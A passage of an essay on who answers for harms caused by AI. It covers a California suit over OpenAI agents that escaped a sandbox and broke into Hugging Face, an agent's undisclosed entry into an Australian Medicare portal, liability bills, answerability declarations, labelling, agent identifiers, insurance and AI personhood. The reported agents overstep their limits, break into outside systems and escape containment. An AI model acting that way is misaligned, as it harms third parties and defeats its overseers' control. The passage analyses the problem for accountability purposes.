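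The state argues that a company can foresee a kind of harm without knowing who will suffer it, as with the benefits office's 2,000 wrong denials. It does not claim that OpenAI could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in particular. Of the 80 incidents, those that OpenAI knew about before July help show that it could foresee the harm, while later ones show only that the danger continued.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also objected to talk of rogue machines, saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI has not publicly blamed the machines. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published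 detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to the rest of the industry is a weak legal defence, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless. The safeguards and reports may persuade a judge that fewer court-ordered changes are needed.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A public nuisance claim suits this purpose because the state does not have to find each victim or calculate each loss. But the claim would stretch a doctrine that courts have mostly applied to things such as polluted rivers and lead paint, and a judge may think a legislature should set the rules for testing AI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's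 law on frontier AI had not even required OpenAI to report the break-in.

Hugging Face knew it had been a victim and could ask OpenAI for an explanation. In June an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements seem right. If nobody lost money or was injured, there would be little to compensate. But victims can sue only if they know there is someone to sue, and for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not question anyone because they did not know that anything had happened.

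Some acts by agents are also speech. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint links this report to press coverage of an Anthropic model's tip about an unsolved murder. A person who invents such a tip commits a crime if he knows that it is false. Here, there may have been no person who knew that the tip existed, and the detectives had no informant to question about how he knew.

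Computer crime law is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it depends on intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders and punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could charge someone who told an agent to break in. But if an agent broke in because a company had tested it carelessly, the prosecutor would have to prove an intention that perhaps nobody had.

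### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to close that gap. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called for laws making technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. This put him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

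Civil liability without proof of intention is easy to defend here. Hugging Face could do little to prevent OpenAI's tests from going wrong, while OpenAI could do a great deal. If OpenAI has to pay for the damage whether or not it intended it, it has a reason to find precautions worth their cost, including ones a court would never think of. Criminal liability is harder to justify, because punishment normally expresses blame, and an engineer who took every reasonable precaution does not deserve blame. A narrower offence of recklessly running dangerous agents would fit the cases that trouble people most, because it would punish someone for a choice she made.

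An operator such as a bakery that uses an agent to reorder flour cannot inspect the model or test it against thousands of attacks. If the agent breaks into a supplier's database to find a lower price, the developer should probably pay, unless the bakery had switched off the safeguards or ignored a warning. A rule that made both fully liable would at least let the supplier sue either one, and the bakery and the developer could then dispute their shares. But, as with Aesthetify, the bakery may have signed a contract under which it bears most of the cost.

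*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley has also said AI developers should face product-liability standards. A bill that he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025 would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would spare future plaintiffs like Garcia much of the argument about speech. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It could matter most to people who, like Suzanne Adams, never used the system that allegedly contributed to their injuries.

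## Ways to make someone answerable in advance

A lawsuit can win money for someone harmed by an AI system, but it starts after the harm and may take years. When the pharmacist got the dose wrong, the patient could question her and have the label corrected the same afternoon, and the pharmacist could lose her licence. Several proposals try to put some of these protections in place before an AI system is used. We can compare them by asking whether each one names someone, and whether that party can give reasons, can correct the outcome, and loses something if the output was wrong.

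| Proposal | Names someone? | Can that party give reasons? | Can it correct the outcome? | Does it lose something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of answerability | Yes | With access to the records | With authority over the decision | Reputation, perhaps a job |
| Label or watermark | No | No | No | No |
| Record of a person's edits | Usually | If the person understood the text | Perhaps | Reputation |
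| Agent identifier and activity record | Yes, if someone can trace it | Better than without the record | Not by itself | Only if a law or contract adds a penalty |
| Right to reach a person | Yes | With access to the file | With authority over the decision | Rarely |
| Insurance | Someone to pay | No | With money only | Yes |
| Legal personhood for AI | The AI | Doubtful | Only if someone gives it the power | Its assets, if it has any |

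### Taking answerability by declaration

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system just by declaring that they are. He was replying to Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who had suggested that a senior military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did under her command. Kiener objected that blame requires fault, so a declaration cannot make the commander guilty if she took every reasonable care, and we can blame her without one if she used the weapons carelessly.

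Answerability is different because it consists of obligations, and people can take on obligations voluntarily. A person who made Kiener's declaration would owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, and might also have to check on their recovery and take steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener compares this to promising, which gives the recipient control over what the promiser must do, including the power to release them from the obligation. He thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, not just in getting one as a favour. Only people involved in developing or using the system can make the declaration, because a stranger who claimed responsibility would have little to tell the victims and might insult them.

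An obvious weakness is that such declarations are voluntary. Kiener replies that they could be a condition of certain jobs. For example, the benefits office could appoint a director only if she agreed to answer for its automated denials. This seems fairer than making her accept blame in advance, because a director who had done nothing wrong would owe claimants her time and attention but would not face punishment.

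Kiener has since argued in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem with AI is that too many people are answerable, not too few. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. Kiener draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers, safety consultants and user of a driverless vehicle may all be answerable if it kills someone. The family cannot question them all, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. Someone can solve this problem by stepping forward, which gives the family permission to hold her to account.

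This version is easier to accept because the declaration no longer has to create responsibility where none existed. It also fits the case of the benefits claimant, who had many people to ask but no reason to choose any particular one.

The declaration's value is less clear if nobody knows how the system reached its result. Kiener says that being answerable does not require a detailed explanation. The lorry driver may only need to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. That may be enough for parents who want to know whether he was careless. But the claimant wants to know why the office counted her brother's repayment as income, and she would not learn that if the office said only that it had done its best.

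Still, people can sensibly promise an answer they do not yet have. A new headteacher who promises to find out why her predecessor expelled a pupil may know nothing about the case, but she can read the file, question the staff and readmit him. If the school had shredded the file and only the governors could readmit him, her promise would mean very little. The value of a declaration by the director of the benefits office likewise depends on which records she can open and which decisions she can reverse. Even if nobody can discover why the system denied a claim, she can have an official decide it again from the beginning and give reasons for the new decision.

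### Who may vouch for a system

Unlike Kiener's declaration, which is about harm, vouching is about whether people should rely on a system at all. Sparrow and Flenady think vouching is the only way to bridge the testimony gap. They expect someone qualified to vouch for a machine to have, in most cases, some way to check that it is working properly. Membership of a professional association can help show that the person's judgement is sound.

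They add that the people who rely on a system must be able to judge what it is for as well as whether it works. Their example is software that predicts crime. An expert's testimony that it is reliable does not settle whether the police should use it to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed.

The regulation of medicines suggests some more specific conditions. Regulators have approved drugs whose workings nobody fully understood, because trials showed that they were safe and effective enough. But an approval covers particular uses and doses, manufacturers must report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw it. A regulator that vouched for the benefits system could similarly be required to:

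- test it on files like the ones it will handle, including some with loans and gifts;
- publish the error rate and state which decisions the approval covers;
- test it again whenever the developer changes the model;
- suspend the approval if appeals reveal a pattern of mistakes.

Retesting would be the hardest of these to keep up, because a software company can replace a model between one day's claims and the next, whereas a drug company cannot change the chemistry of its tablets that quickly.

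Someone who vouches for an AI system, however carefully, answers only for its general reliability. If she certified that it wrongly denies no more than 2 per cent of claims, one wrong denial does not show that she was mistaken, and the claimant still needs somebody else to answer for that decision. The person or body that vouches may also have little to lose. Regulators, for example, seldom compensate people harmed by a drug they approved, although a doctor who recommends a bad system can lose her licence.

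### Labels and provenance

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act takes the more modest approach of telling people when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* set out the main duties. Developers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

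Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), amended the Act just before that date. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that it gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August had to carry the marks from that date. FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

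The rule on text is narrow. Under the European Commission's detailed guidance (2026), text counts as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. The letter to the benefits claimant would therefore seem to need no label, but the chat window on the office's website would have to make clear that it is an AI system.

Publishers can also leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* describes this exception as demanding. The reviewer must examine the substance of the text and check its facts, and an automated or superficial check does not count. If AI substantially changes the text after the editor approves it, the exception no longer applies. The public must also be able to identify the person or company with editorial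 responsibility.

This exception does more for accountability than the rule itself. A website can comply with the rule by labelling an article that nobody is prepared to defend. To publish the article without a label, it must have someone check it and say who is responsible for it. However, the law allows the responsible party to be a company, so the reader may learn only the name of a business.

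A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text or images as a model's output. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) objects that it shows only where the content came from, not whether it is true or how much a person contributed. The paper describes a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check everything. A label on the finished article would not tell readers which part the AI had supplied. Paraphrasing can also remove watermarks, forgers can add them to human work, and readers may come to assume that anything without one is genuine.

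These are good objections to labelling work that a person already answers for, and Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks are useful against spam and networks of bots. The benefits letter falls between these two cases. No editor revised it, so labelling it as machine-written would be accurate. The claimant might then read the reasons more sceptically, but she would still not know who to ring.

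Germani and Spitale's example of *Hypnocracy* also suggests that a false name can matter more than a missing label. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici wrote the book with AI and published it under the invented name Jianwei Xun. Germani and Spitale point out that an "AI-generated" label would have been only partly accurate. But until Colamedici revealed the experiment, readers who disagreed with the book didn't know whom to argue with. His real name on the cover would have solved that problem, however much of the text he wrote himself.

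Another proposal is "proof-of-interaction", from *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (Srivastava, 2025). A writing program would log how a person and a model produced a document, and each would sign its contribution cryptographically. The program could prove that a person had edited the text without revealing the edits. Every published text would then be traceable to at least one accountable human.

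Srivastava acknowledges that the system would be tedious to use, could expose private information and would not stop people from faking edits, though it would make deception harder. A larger problem is that an edit is poor evidence of judgement. The reviewer who has 96 seconds for each denial could change a comma in all 300 letters, and the record would show human involvement in every one. The record would be more useful if it showed which documents he had opened and for how long, but that would also let his employer monitor him all day.

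### Identifiers and records for AI agents

An AI agent can harm people who never read anything it writes. Suppose an agent books tables at twelve restaurants for the same evening, so that its user can choose at the last minute, and never cancels the other eleven. A restaurant left with an empty table has only the contact details on the booking, which are a made-up name and an email address that nobody reads.

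To find out who can answer for the booking, the restaurant or an investigator would need to know which agent made it, which company runs that agent, whom it acted for and what that person had allowed it to do. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would give this kind of information, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues showed how to extend the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent would carry a digital credential identifying it and the user who authorised it, and setting out the limits of that authority.

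The identifier helps the restaurant find someone, but an activity record is needed to explain what happened. The record should include the user's instructions, the model version, the messages and web pages the agent received, the actions it took and any approvals it requested. The company could then tell whether the user asked for twelve tables, the agent booked them without being asked, or another program misled the agent. The record may not show why the model chose as it did, but it narrows down who should have prevented the mistake.

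Such records seriously threaten privacy. An agent that handles someone's daily affairs may book her medical appointments, read her messages and help her look for a divorce lawyer. A log detailed enough to explain a mistaken booking would contain most of this too. Hackers could steal it, the police could demand it, and her husband might read it if they share an account.

Vehicle number plates suggest a partial solution. A driver who sees a car hit a cyclist can write down the number without learning the owner's name, which the registration authority discloses only for certain purposes. An AI agent could show a restaurant a number that only the company running the agent could connect with a customer. The company could forward a complaint without revealing the customer's name unless a court ordered it to, and delete most of the log after a few months. But it would still hold the log until then,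 and it may want the data for its own purposes.

People with bad intentions can also run an agent on their own computer without any identifier. Websites could turn away unidentified agents, but this would also exclude people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a worker reporting a dangerous employer. An agent that breaks into a computer system will not identify itself, so identifiers would probably have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Good records do help investigators work out afterwards what the agents did.

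### A right to reach a person

The people most frustrated by AI often know which company they are dealing with but cannot get past its chatbot. Some laws now help them reach a person. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person on request. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, whose rules apply from June 2026, lets consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool request human help before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person on request.

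*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) bases the case for such a right on the respect that people owe one another as equals. It uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he did, and he owes you either compliance or a reason for refusing. Such a demand makes sense only if the other party can recognise your right to make it. In the paper's view, a helpdesk chatbot recognises nothing, even when it produces the words "I am sorry to hear that".

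They conclude that customers who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves, even if the company has pressured them into it. This seems harsh, because a passenger who types a polite complaint into a chatbot may see it as a form to fill in, and we don't usually think people degrade themselves by filling in forms politely. The argument works better as a criticism of the company. If it makes its staff almost impossible to reach, it has made it so that nobody has to consider the passenger's demand.

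A right to reach a person is of little use if that person can't resolve the problem. In the benefits office, a clerk already answers the telephone, but she can see little beyond the letter. A rule about how quickly someone answers would be easy to check, but it would not help. The claimant needs someone who can open her file and has the authority to accept the loan agreement, and a law could require that.

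Laws on automated decisions come closer to making someone answerable, because they cover the result as well as the conversation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does, but people must be able to give their side, obtain human intervention and contest a significant decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems the right to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation might show that the office had counted the March deposit as income, but the claimant would still need a right of review to get the mistake corrected.

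### Insurance

Insurance can make sure that somebody has money to pay for a mistake, though it cannot give the claimant reasons. It can also encourage caution beforehand. An insurer that expects to pay for wrong denials may do some of a regulator's work, because it has reason to inspect the system, charge a careless office more and refuse to cover a reckless one.

Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposed wording covered claims from any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. A small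 business whose policy contained such an exclusion might discover only after its chatbot had caused harm that it wasn't covered. If the business then went bankrupt, the person harmed might win in court and still receive nothing.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In May 2025 the Financial Times described one from Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, which pays if a system performs worse than expected. It could pay if a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time in its first tests later fell to 85 per cent, but not if the chatbot stayed at 95 per cent, even though one answer in twenty would still be wrong. The wrong answer Moffatt received about the bereavement fare might have been one of those expected mistakes, in which case such a policy would not have covered it.

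Governments could require those who deploy AI in risky fields to carry insurance that pays victims even for expected errors, much as most countries require drivers to insure against injuring others. But a company insured against its mistakes loses less by making them, unless the insurer checks its conduct and raises its premium.

### AI as a legal person or a minister

A more radical proposal is to make the AI system itself answerable in law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although they have no bodies or feelings. If an AI agent had its own bank account, a person it harmed could sue it without first working out which developer, deployer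 or user was to blame.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future AI systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and make binding contracts, because they would then lose by fighting. These rights would give AI systems what Roy thinks they lack. The argument depends on the systems having goals that property would serve, which is a reason to consider the proposal for future systems but not to rely on it for the benefits office's software.

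The main objection to personhood, which Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised in 2017, is that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liability. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its 200 robots as a legal person and gives each one €5,000. If a robot injures a pedestrian who needs €400,000 for her care, she can sue the robot but collect only €5,000, while the company keeps its profits. Personhood would bring back, in a stronger form, the defense that California's AB 316 took away.

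Supporters of legal personhood for robots can reply that courts sometimes hold the owners of a sham company liable, and that the law could require each robot to carry insurance. But the insurance could pay for an injured pedestrian's care just as well if the company held the policy instead of the robot. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

A government can also give an AI system an office without making it a person. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant already used on the government's public services website, as the minister who would oversee public procurement. Albania has had many procurement scandals, and Rama said this would free tenders from corruption. Software cannot take a bribe, but it can still produce corrupt results if someone corrupt chooses its data, writes its instructions or decides which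 tenders it receives.

The title did not make Diella answerable as a human minister is. A human minister can lose her post, her reputation and, if she has broken the law, her freedom. She can also tell parliament that the prime minister ordered her to favour a bidder, or resign because she disagrees with him. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional because Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could be elected to parliament. The president's decree made Rama, the prime minister, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Legally, Rama could therefore be questioned about a suspicious contract, though Diella's title may have made that harder to see.

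A losing bidder would need to know which criteria the system had applied and who could reopen the tender. It would help to publish the criteria and scores and to give an independent body the power to overturn the result. A government can do both without a virtual minister. In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. A court can question them to test that suspicion and punish them if it proves true.
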